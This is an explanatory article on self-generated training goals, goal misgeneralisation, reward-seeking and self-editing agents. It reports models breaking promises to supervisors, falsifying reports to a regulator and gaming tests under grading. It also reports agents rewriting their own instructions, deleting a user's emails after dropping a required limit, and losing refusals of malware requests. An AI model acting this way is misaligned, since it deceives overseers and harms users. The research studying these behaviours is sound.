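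A language model could judge the speeches, but such judges are easy to fool. Yu and colleagues tested nine of them on 150 examples designed to mislead a judge with length, formatting or a confident tone. Without further guidance, their average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and guessing between two answers would score 0.5. With an explicit list of criteria, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. As with the Guide for theorems, written standards helped a lot, but even the best judge was wrong about one time in six, and training would tend to lead a proposer or solver to those errors.

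Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid both a checker and a judge. Their proposer writes a request $q$ and a hint $h$, for example "write a toast for my sister's wedding" and "build it around one shared memory". A second model, the generator, answers without the hint. The proposer's reward is based on how much less likely that answer becomes once the generator sees the hint:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big]$$

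where $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the tokens of the unaided answer and $\pi$ is the generator's probability. A value of 0.05 means that the hint makes a typical token about 5% less likely. The generator then answers again with the hint, and training teaches it to prefer the hinted answer.

The formula measures how much the hint changes the answer, and a bad hint can change it as much as a good one. "Write it in Latin" would produce a large $\delta$ but a worse toast. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of their method, but the guarantee depends on hinted answers usually being better. They also had to add protections that penalise long hints and near-duplicate requests, and that discard pairs in which the hinted answer is much longer or very repetitive.

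The proposer is trained to maximize $\delta$, but the generator trains only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$. One stated reason is that a very high value may mean the hint gave away the answer. In a test on one model, training on the upper half barely improved the average score, from 33.95 to 34.04, while training on the lower half raised it to 34.96. The differences are small, but they fit the usual pattern of a proxy being less reliable at its extremes.

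After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. The score for open-ended conversation, the kind of task the method was meant for, fell slightly for Qwen (8.94 to 8.47) and rose for Llama (24.12 to 27.86). A language model judged those conversations, so some of the change may reflect style. The largest gain was on a set of competition maths problems, where Qwen's score rose from 7.19 to 12.40, even though more than 70% of the training requests were for advice, writing and other things that no program can check. Self-play without a checker has so far produced small gains, and the most reliable ones are on tests with right answers.

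### Learning from invented programs alone

All these systems start from a model already trained on a great deal of human writing. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two networks that have random weights. A generator writes programs in a very simple language, and a learner tries to predict the bytes they print. Every program in the language runs and produces some output, so a validity gate would have nothing to reject, and the usefulness of the training problems depends on which programs the generator learns to write.

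The researchers first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can satisfy that by printing random bytes. They turned to a form of learning progress instead:

$$r = \big|\big\langle \nabla L(y),\ P \odot (\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \big\rangle\big|$$

Here $y$ is a program's output and $\nabla L(y)$ describes how training on it would change the learner. The difference $\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{now}}$ records how the learner has changed over the last half of its training, and $P$ rescales each setting. A program earns a high reward if it would change the learner a lot and along the same line as its recent progress. Random bytes push the learner in directions that don't accumulate over time, so they should earn little. Because of the absolute value, a program that would undo recent progress can also earn a high reward.

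The generator soon found programs that print recognisable sequences. The Fibonacci numbers appeared by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. As the researchers increased the computation, the learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, even though it had never trained on any outside data. Learners trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly. Those trained on human-designed artificial grammars did better on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

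These learners had fewer than 25 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the 7B models that trained on Python and Lean. Real data also had a small influence, because the researchers used web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate. But the result shows that problems can be relevant even if nobody designed them for a particular task. Copying, repetition and nesting occur in nearly all data, so practice with them helps with almost any task.

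Cowsik and colleagues distinguish this general structure from facts about a particular world, which data a model invents for itself cannot provide. A household robot trained this way might quickly learn that plates go back where they came from, but it would still have to look in the cupboards, or ask, to find out where a particular family keeps them.

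## Objectives that form or change without anyone specifying them

People write the reward even for a model that invents its own training problems. That reward does not determine what the trained system will pursue, because training only tests the system in the situations it meets there. A system that can edit its own code or instructions may also start to pursue something else after training. In both cases, a new objective can arise without anyone deciding on it.

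### Thirty-one rules for tidying

The robot that put a red shoe in the toy box had seen only red toys in training. Suppose those toys were also all plastic, smaller than a shoe and on the floor, and nothing else the robot saw had any of these properties. "Collect toys", "collect red things" and "collect small plastic things" then pick out exactly the same objects. With five properties (being a toy and the other four), there are

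$$2^5 - 1 = 31$$

rules that require one or more of them, and a robot that follows any of the 31 earns the full reward. Which rule it learns may depend on something as incidental as which property its camera detects most easily.

The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022). The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, which were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents kept collecting more than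 they could use.

Placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun failure much rarer. In the toy example, one blue toy would likewise rule out the 16 rules that require red, and a large, blue, wooden toy on a shelf would leave only the right rule. But the CoinRun researchers knew which feature to vary, and nobody can list every property that happens to coincide with success in a real kitchen.

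### Whether a trained model contains an objective

The CoinRun agent behaved as if its goal were to reach the end of the level. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues made precise the idea that a trained model can have its own objective. The base objective is what training optimises, such as the number of coins collected. The trained model may itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches among options for those that score well on a standard represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser and its internal standard the mesa-objective.

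A household robot trained to maximize the number of toys it boxes might contain a planner that compares several plans and picks the one that boxes the most red things. The base objective is the number of toys boxed, and the mesa-objective is the number of red things boxed. Training would not correct the difference as long as the two numbers agreed.

A trained model need not contain an explicit objective. A CoinRun agent could reach the end of every level by moving right and jumping when something is in the way, without representing the end of the level as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which people design to keep water in but which does not search for ways to do so. They also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what a system's behaviour appears to optimise, so an observer can attribute a behavioural objective to a system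 that does no searching.

The distinction affects how a system is likely to behave in a new situation. A robot that searches for ways to box red things may work out how to open a locked drawer containing a red scarf, while a robot with a habit of grasping red things on the floor will probably bump into the drawer. Goal misgeneralisation covers both robots because its definition refers only to behaviour. The CoinRun result is therefore good evidence that training can produce an unintended goal in the behavioural sense, but little evidence about whether the network contains a mesa-objective.

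### Pleasing the grader

The rule "do whatever earns reward" fits every training record, however varied. A language model may be able to learn this rule because its training data describes how developers train and test models. Researchers use the term "reward-seeking" for the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

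Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means scoring highly without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model that could cheat on its tests, but refrains because it expects a grader to notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. Its reason for not cheating may not hold in other settings.

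Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that cares about the developer's wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about their graders. Telling a model what its grader likes is unreliable, because capable models often suspect a test. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 interpreted the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

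Instead, they had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents described a world in which the grader prefers, say, single quotation marks in code, while the leadership of OpenAI prefers double ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents covered only what each party wanted and never how an AI system behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

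$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, such as single quotation marks. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, and $\neg f$ is the opposite feature. If one copy of the model uses single quotation marks 80% of the time when the grader likes them, and the other uses them 30% of the time when the grader dislikes them, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with leadership would have a negative gap.

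The conflict between the two parties is essential because, in early experiments where the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional European law required a certain style and concluded that leadership must support the law. A model that read only about the grader might adopt the grader's style to please its users.

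### Promises and the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a long reinforcement-learning run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early snapshots to the late ones, though the rise was uncertain on some sets. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to its grader's preferences in particular, rather than to everyone's.

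They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
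|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before it trained on any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Its behaviour changed a great deal when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late snapshot may already have been acting as though its grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they made the model think more about honesty in general. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

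To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, by the same measure, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model had. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing their test files. Learning to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Nothing in the documents mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned more than that one trick.

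### How much this says about what models want

These results are good evidence that beliefs about a grader can change how a model behaves, and that this sensitivity grew during one training run. They are weaker evidence about training in general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports that the effect did not appear when the same method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning.

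Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may have failed to affect it. Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions before their own documents worked reliably, and they warn that a null result in a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the method needs adjusting. Training a model on documents may also have side effects, but a side effect that is the same at every snapshot can't explain why the gap grew.

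The measure also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval so that training leaves some other goal intact. Its behavior would look the same in both cases while it is being graded, but could differ sharply once grading stops. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues state that their definition covers both. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the common reaction that o3, at the end of this run, was "just" seeking reward on the current task and was therefore less worrying. The commenter thinks "we can't tell what it is".

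Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is one of several closely related things a model might pursue. For example, a model could aim for reward over the whole task, or just for whatever makes training reinforce its current action. Models with either aim would follow a grader in the experiments above, so it would be hard to tell them apart. Similarly, while the family was at home, it would be hard to tell whether a household robot was tidying for praise or to avoid being reset.

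Evidence from inside models bears more directly on mesa-objectives. Højmark and colleagues describe tests by Anthropic on its Claude Fable 5 model, which represented environments differently according to how easily it could exploit them for reward. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The representation therefore affected behaviour, but a mesa-objective in Hubinger's sense also requires a search for options that score well, which the tests did not establish.

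### Why varied training may not help

In CoinRun, a little variety in training corrected the agent's goal. But *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simple mathematical model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In its model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a model can succeed in each training environment either with a local trick that works only there or by reasoning about the grader, which works everywhere. The local trick starts out 1,000 times as common. Each update doubles the weight of whatever succeeded, and there is enough computing power for 12 updates. If all 12 take place in one environment, both strategies double 12 times, so the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If they are spread over 12 environments, each trick doubles once,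 while reasoning about the grader doubles 12 times and gains a relative factor of

$$2^{12-1} = 2{,}048$$

It ends up about twice as common as the local trick in every environment.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

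The prediction is about which way training pushes a model, so it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in any existing model. Doing what the user wants also works almost everywhere. In the invented example, if the grader rewards what the user wants in all 12 environments, following the user's wishes doubles 12 times too, and variety gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. If the grader is wrong in one of the 12, reward-seeking gains a factor of two. Even a small share of faulty graders could add up over thousands of updates, but on this reasoning the faults matter at least as much as the variety. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that widening the range of training tasks cannot remove a reward-seeker that predicts its graders correctly, because it scores just as well as a model with the intended aims.

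### Proving a change or testing it

So far, people have run the training that shaped the objective. A system that rewrites itself can alter its behaviour without them. Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the strictest version of such a system in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It needs a proof that

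$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

where $u$ is the total reward that the machine will earn in future. The second option includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, so the proof shows that waiting would be worse.

A Gödel machine's utility function $u$ stays fixed, and the machine evaluates every rewrite by it. If the machine's assumptions about the world are true, it cannot drift away from $u$ through a series of small mistakes. But $u$ may be a poor proxy. If the machine runs a household robot and $u$ counts only how many times a toy is put in the box, it could prove that it should rewrite itself to empty and refill the box faster. It is also extremely hard for a program acting in the real world to find proofs that a rewrite is worthwhile, and some worthwhile rewrites have no such proof.

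The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, replaces proof with testing. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system tests the edited version on programming problems. The system archives working versions and favours those with high scores when choosing which to develop further. The agent changes the tools and instructions around its language model, but not the model itself. On SWE-bench, a standard test at the time, the best version solved 50% of the problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

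One variant scored highly without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. This happened more often when the checks were visible to the system.

People set the tests, so the Darwin Gödel Machine did not choose its own top-level objective. But anything the tests leave out can change unnoticed. Suppose each accepted edit randomly makes the code one unit easier or harder for people to read. After 100 edits, the typical change is about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units in either direction. If high-scoring edits also tend to reduce readability by 0.2 units each, the average loss is 20 units, although no single edit looks alarming. A Gödel machine could also lose readability if $u$ left it out, but it would need a proof that each edit served $u$.

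### Agents that edit their own instructions

Many agents built on language models keep notes and instructions in files they can edit, so they can change their behavior without changing their code. Such notes can affect how well an agent performs, as they did on the simulated island.

Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf. In one, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. In the other, the user had told the agent to ask before acting on an email inbox. When its working memory became full, the agent shortened it, lost this instruction and began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Nobody had attacked this agent, and it continued its task without the limit the user had set.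 Both incidents are anecdotes, so they show that such changes happen but not how often.

Shuai Shao and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They let a coding agent build up a memory from its own experience of programming tasks, then asked it to write malicious software. The agent refused about 99% of the requests before it had this memory and about 54% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from under 1% to about 21%. The agent's underlying model had not changed, and nobody had told it to be less careful. The agent may have learned mainly to complete tasks because its memory was full of completed ones. A loss of caution is narrower than a change of final goal, but the agent would still have done things its operators had not approved.

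An agent can drift from its goal even if it isn't allowed to edit anything. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing aims during a long task. Every model drifted to some degree, though the best one kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. The models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Letting agents edit their own instructions could make such drift last longer, because an agent that writes a mistaken aim into its instructions will read it again in the next session.

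### A certificate that expires

Suppose that someone tests a self-editing agent thoroughly and declares it safe. Sheth and colleagues argue that the declaration may stop being true as the agent keeps changing. Let the artifact $A$ be a new version of the agent, for example, and let $h(A)$ be the harm it does. The estimated risk of a future artifact, given what an observer knows at time $t$, is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$$

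where $M_t$ is the observer's state of knowledge. The observer accepts an artifact if its risk is no more than a threshold $\epsilon$. The certificate fails if

$$\exists\, t < t' < t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'}) \leq \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

In words, an artifact at time $t'$ looks safe enough, but one at a later time $t^*$ does not. A second formula of the same form covers alignment, with a measure of conflict with human values in place of risk.

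Both estimates in the formula use what the observer knows at time $t$. Strictly, then, it describes a danger that the observer could already have calculated when issuing the certificate, and could have dealt with by setting an expiry date. A worse case is one that the observer would have accepted at the time and would reject after learning more:

$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \leq \epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_{t^*}(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

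A family might approve a robot that rewrites its own cleaning routine and have no reason to expect that the routine's 40th version would mix bleach with an acidic cleaner.

The argument shows only that a certificate can expire. The robot with its growing row of forks is open-ended, but its risk stays at zero forever if the forks are harmless. How quickly a certificate loses its value depends on what the system can change and what it can reach. An agent that can edit only its notes on chess openings needs far less re-examination than one that can edit the rules about when to ask permission.

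### Whether testing again is enough

The natural reply is to test the system repeatedly, and Sheth and colleagues themselves call for continuous evaluation. The arithmetic is encouraging at first. Suppose an agent edits itself every night and one edit in a thousand makes it unsafe. Over two years, the chance of at least one such edit is

$$1 - 0.999^{730} \approx 52\%$$

A single test at the start catches none of these edits. A perfect test every 30 days would limit the average unsafe period to about 15 days. If each test had an independent 50% chance of missing the problem, the average would rise to about 45 days, which may still be tolerable if the agent can do only reversible damage in that time.

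Another option is to test every change before it takes effect. If the test wrongly accepts 5% of harmful changes, about five will get through for every 100 proposed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses this problem with a gate that has a fixed error budget for the system's whole life. Every change must pass a statistical test, and the gate issues a certificate that people can audit.

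A simple way to divide such a budget is to allow the $n$-th change an error rate of

$$\alpha_n = \frac{0.05}{n(n+1)}$$

These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many changes the system proposes. The first change gets 2.5%, and the hundredth gets about five in a million. In many standard tests, the evidence needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed error rate shrinks, so the hundredth change would need roughly three times as much evidence as the first. A lifetime limit on errors can therefore be practical.

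However, the budget covers only what the test measures. Sengupta notes that a self-changing agent breaks the usual assumptions behind statistical guarantees, because it also influences the data and the evaluator. His system therefore keeps the underlying model frozen and allows changes only to a small add-on and to the software around the model. The gate can then select only among things the frozen model could already do, which limits both surprises and discoveries. He ran each evaluation only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

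Repeated tests also help less when they miss problems for the same reason. Two tests that each miss half of all problems will together miss a quarter if their mistakes are independent, but half if they miss the same problems. Reward-seeking is an especially serious shared cause. The late o3 snapshot broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. If a similar model believed that every safety test rewarded honesty, it could pass them all and behave quite differently when it thought that nobody was grading it. Adding more tests of the same kind would mostly produce more good behavior under observation.

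Testers can reduce this problem by varying the tests and examining records of ordinary use, where the agent has less reason to think that anyone is grading it. Sheth and colleagues recommend tests that evolve with the system and attempts to provoke failures in the whole process by which the system changes. But if the tests keep changing, a higher score may come from an easier test, so it helps to keep some fixed questions that the agent never sees outside the tests.

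Testing alone also does not undo a bad change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of 683 papers, covers containment and recovery as well as monitoring. Restoring the agent's files from a week earlier would have removed the instructions that OpenClaw added to its own configuration, but it would not have recovered the deleted emails.

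## Steering self-chosen goals towards what people need

Tests and backups deal with an objective after an agent has acquired it, but people can also influence which goals the agent takes up. They can limit the goals it can represent, influence which of those it practises, change the reward for reaching them, or let it explore freely and keep only the results they want. The family could leave the medicine cupboard out of the household robot's vocabulary, suggest that it practise with wine glasses, or reward it for moving gently. They could also wait, look at everything it has learned, and delete the fork-laying. Stepping in late gives the robot more freedom to find something unexpected, but also more time to break things.

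### Teaching an agent that picks its own goals

Sigaud and colleagues start from research on how children learn. A teacher can set every goal, leave the child to play alone, or join in and nudge the play in a useful direction, which educators call guided play. Many educators believe guided play works best, but in 2021 it had no real counterpart in AI. The closest examples were a few autotelic agents with simulated tutors.

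One of these, IMAGINE, explores a simulated playground while the tutor describes some of what it does, such as "you grasped a red rose". The agent treats each description as a possible goal, learns to recognise when it is true, and rewards itself for making it true again. The tutor gives no orders, but influences which goals the agent sets by choosing which events to describe. The tutor's control is loose because IMAGINE also invents goals by swapping words that occur in similar sentences. For example, a robot that had heard only about folding towels and washing plates might try to fold the plates.

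Another agent, GANGSTR, stacks five blocks with a simulated arm, and its tutor influences which goals it practises. The tutor keeps a map of the arrangements the agent has reached. It sets one at the edge of the map as a goal and, if the agent succeeds, sets a new one that is a single block move further on. The agent stores both and can practise them alone later. When the researchers varied the share of tutored episodes from none to all, the agent learned most with a moderate share. However, the tutor was a program with a complete map of the possible arrangements, which a family would not have for its kitchen.

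Sigaud and colleagues also listed 19 properties that make teaching work between children and adults, and checked existing agents against them. IMAGINE, GANGSTR and the related agent DECSTR could not tell when someone was trying to teach them, learn by watching others, or infer what a teacher meant from the choice of example. They also could not ask questions or say what they had understood, so a tutor had to guess from their behaviour whether a lesson had worked. GANGSTR immediately pursued every suggested goal and could not weigh it against its own. Fluent language was missing or rudimentary in every approach they compared. Language models have since supplied much of this fluency, and they can also replace the tutor.

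### Language models as a source of goals

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 three jobs supporting an agent in a kitchen simulated in text. After each attempt of 25 actions, the model read the record and listed up to ten goals the agent had achieved, intentionally or not. It also proposed new goals, each combining two to four that the agent had already mastered, and judged whether the agent had reached each goal.

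In 10,000 attempts, the agent collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, including "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" and "waste food". The researchers had separately written a list of 69 goals that people might care about, such as slicing a potato, and never showed it to the agent. At the end, they searched the agent's stored routines with a hand-written checker and found routines that achieved about 98% of the goals on the list.

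People could steer this agent with very little text. The instructions for describing past attempts contained 11 examples, and replacing simple ones ("roast a white onion") with more elaborate ones made the agent's goals more varied and more abstract. However, the most complex goals were all variations on preparing a meal. Colas and colleagues attributed this to the kitchen having only 18 pieces of furniture, tools and ingredients. For the same reason, many of the 9,000 descriptions must be rewordings or minor combinations.

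### Language models as judges of interest

Other researchers used a language model to choose among goals. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, set out to keep learning progress from favouring trivial skills. They argue that hand-written formulas for what is interesting fall foul of Goodhart's law, so they ask a language model instead. Their system practises task $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i = LP_i \times m_i$$

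where $LP_i$ is the agent's learning progress, and $m_i$ is 1 if the model calls the task interesting and 0.001 if it calls it boring.

The robot in the earlier example spent 98% of its time balancing spoons because it improved by 0.4 at that and by only 0.01 at washing wine glasses. If the model labels spoon balancing as boring, the weight of that task falls to 0.0004 and washing glasses gets 96% of the time. If the model wrongly labels washing glasses as boring instead, that task gets about 0.0025%, so a single wrong label practically removes a skill from training.

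The researchers tested this in Crafter, a gathering and crafting game, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible for the agent.

| How the agent chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the model's verdict | 82 | 14 |

The guided agent learned more tasks of both kinds, even though it hardly practised the boring ones. Many boring tasks repeated a basic one, such as collecting several pieces of wood, so an agent that had learned the basic skills could often do them. The model's verdicts worked almost as well as a perfect judge's. But the test was fairly easy, because the boring tasks were repeats, combinations or rewordings of the interesting ones. A judge could do well by spotting near-duplicates, without knowing what people need.

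*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) goes further by having a language model write new tasks along with the code for their environments. A second check then compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive to determine whether it is interestingly different. This catches repetition, but the archive provides little information about what people want because the system filled it itself. More recent judges tend to be given a narrower question. The Guide in the 2026 theorem-proving experiments, for example, scored each invented theorem against a target that people had chosen. Models picked goals quite differently from people in the potion game, which suggests that narrower questions are safer.

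### Comparing pairs of behaviours

An agent that learns a set of diverse skills has no list of tasks to filter, so people have to guide it through the reward. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, give the example of a robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. The water arrives, so judging only the outcome would miss the problem. Their method, HaSD, shows a person two stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. A network learns from the answers to predict a reward $r_{\text{human}}$, and the agent earns

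$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{human}} + (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

where $z$ is a vector that labels the current skill and $\phi$ turns a state into a vector of the same length. The second term is large when the move from $s$ to $s'$ goes far in the direction that the label specifies, so different labels lead to different behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the human preferences count.

In a simulated round room with four hazardous areas, the unguided method covered the whole room, hazards included. HaSD mostly avoided the hazards and still covered much of the rest, but coverage shrank as $\alpha$ rose. The researchers also trained a controller to reach random places in the room using only the learned skills and no information about the hazards. It reached 99.5% of its goals with the unguided skills, at an average safety cost of 12.0, and 98.5% with HaSD's skills, at an average safety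 cost of 6.7. A rival method that satisfied the preferences first and added diversity afterwards had a safety cost of only 3.9, but its controller reached just 69% of the goals.

Guidance can also increase variety. In another test, simulated robots shared a room with a box, and the preference was to move the box as far as possible. With all five types of robot, HaSD moved the box to more parts of the room than the unguided method did. Like the robot arm that only moved its gripper, the unguided robots had little incentive to touch the box.

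Nearly all the preferences came from a program that stood in for a person. With only 40 preferences, HaSD's skills were no better aligned than unguided ones. In the one test with real people, the researchers themselves gave 1,400 answers in an hour and got similar results. They already knew the task, and it was simple, so a family would probably need at least an hour.

### Scoring what the camera sees

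Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, replace the person with a model that other developers have already trained. Their method, FoG, needs only two short descriptions, one of what people want and one of what they don't. For a simulated two-legged cheetah, these were that the robot "stands normally" and that it "flips over". CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, compares the camera image with both. The agent then earns

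$$r = f(s') \times r_{\text{skill}}$$

where $r_{\text{skill}}$ is the usual reward for diverse skills. The score $f(s')$ is 1 if the picture is closer to the desired description and a lower number, usually 0, if it is closer to the other one.

Multiplication has an advantage over HaSD's sum, in which a large enough diversity reward for a roll can outweigh the penalty for rolling. In a product, the roll earns nothing if $f = 0$. A robot that stands still also earns nothing, because its skill reward is zero.

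Without guidance, the cheetah learned to roll in all directions and flipped over in more than 70% of its test episodes. FoG's cheetah rarely flipped and covered about as much ground. When the agent received its joint positions instead of pictures, a chatbot wrote the score as a few lines of code that checked whether the body had tilted by more than 90 degrees. FoG also handled a request that would be hard to write as code, for a "twisted" humanoid. People who compared videos of FoG's humanoid and an unguided one judged FoG's more twisted 90% of the time.

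Strict scoring could limit exploration. A four-legged robot that earned nothing while flipped over stayed close to its starting point and still flipped in up to a fifth of cases. When Yang and colleagues raised the score for being flipped over from 0 to 0.1, the robot stopped flipping and explored much more widely. Perhaps it needed some reward for moving before it could learn to move well. Combining two instructions also failed, as a simulated cheetah told to stay upright and avoid the right-hand side learned only to stay upright. In a simulated kitchen, descriptions changed where a robot arm moved, but the researchers found no way to use the resulting skills for kitchen tasks.

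FoG evaluates one moment at a time, so it can't assess how a whole action unfolds. A robot that tips a glass slightly at every step might look fine in each picture but spill all the water before it arrives.

### Naming kinds of behaviour

Comparisons become inefficient when people want several kinds of skill, because someone who prefers a good run to a bad jump has said little about what a good jump looks like. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, therefore ask people to name what they see. A person watches one stretch of behaviour and labels it "running" or "jumping", say, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict the labels. The method, SRSD, divides the skills equally among the named kinds and rewards each skill for being recognisable as its own kind:

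$$r = r_{\text{explore}} + r_{\text{diverse}} + w \log p(c_z \mid s, a)$$

Here $c_z$ is the kind of behaviour assigned to skill $z$, and $p$ is the probability the network gives that kind, given the state and action. The weight $w$ starts at zero and grows as labels arrive, so the agent explores freely at first.

The researchers calculate how often a question tells the agent something about a relevant kind of behaviour. Suppose half of all behaviour is irrelevant and the rest divides equally among $k$ kinds. A label is informative half the time, whatever $k$ is. A comparison made to learn about one chosen kind is informative only if the first example belongs to that kind and the second doesn't, which has probability

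$$\frac{1}{2k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2k}\right)$$

This is 19% for two kinds and 3% for sixteen. In a simulated room where each kind was a different sector to visit, HaSD covered the sectors much worse once there were four or more, while SRSD covered up to sixteen fairly evenly.

On four simulated bodies, SRSD usually beat unguided methods when the agents went on to learn set tasks. When the researchers tested the skills without further training, SRSD still beat one of those methods with as few as 40 labels. However, the named kinds of behaviour were the same tasks that the researchers later used as tests, and the unguided agents had no information about those tasks. SRSD's lead therefore shows that the labels influenced what the agents learned, but not that the skills would suit tasks nobody had named.

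As with HaSD, most of the labels were simulated. When the researchers labelled 400 examples themselves, which took about 20 minutes, the resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, although the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time. The simulator was a rather imperfect proxy for human judgement, partly because it rejected paths that ended just outside a sector, while people often accepted them.

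| | HaSD | FoG | SRSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Which of two behaviours is better | One wanted and one unwanted description | The kind of behaviour, or "irrelevant" |
| Answers in the test with real people | 1,400 in an hour | None during training | 400 in about 20 minutes |
| Tested on | A flat room, and five simulated robots with hazards or a box | A simulated cheetah, ant, quadruped, humanoid and kitchen arm | A flat room and four simulated bodies |
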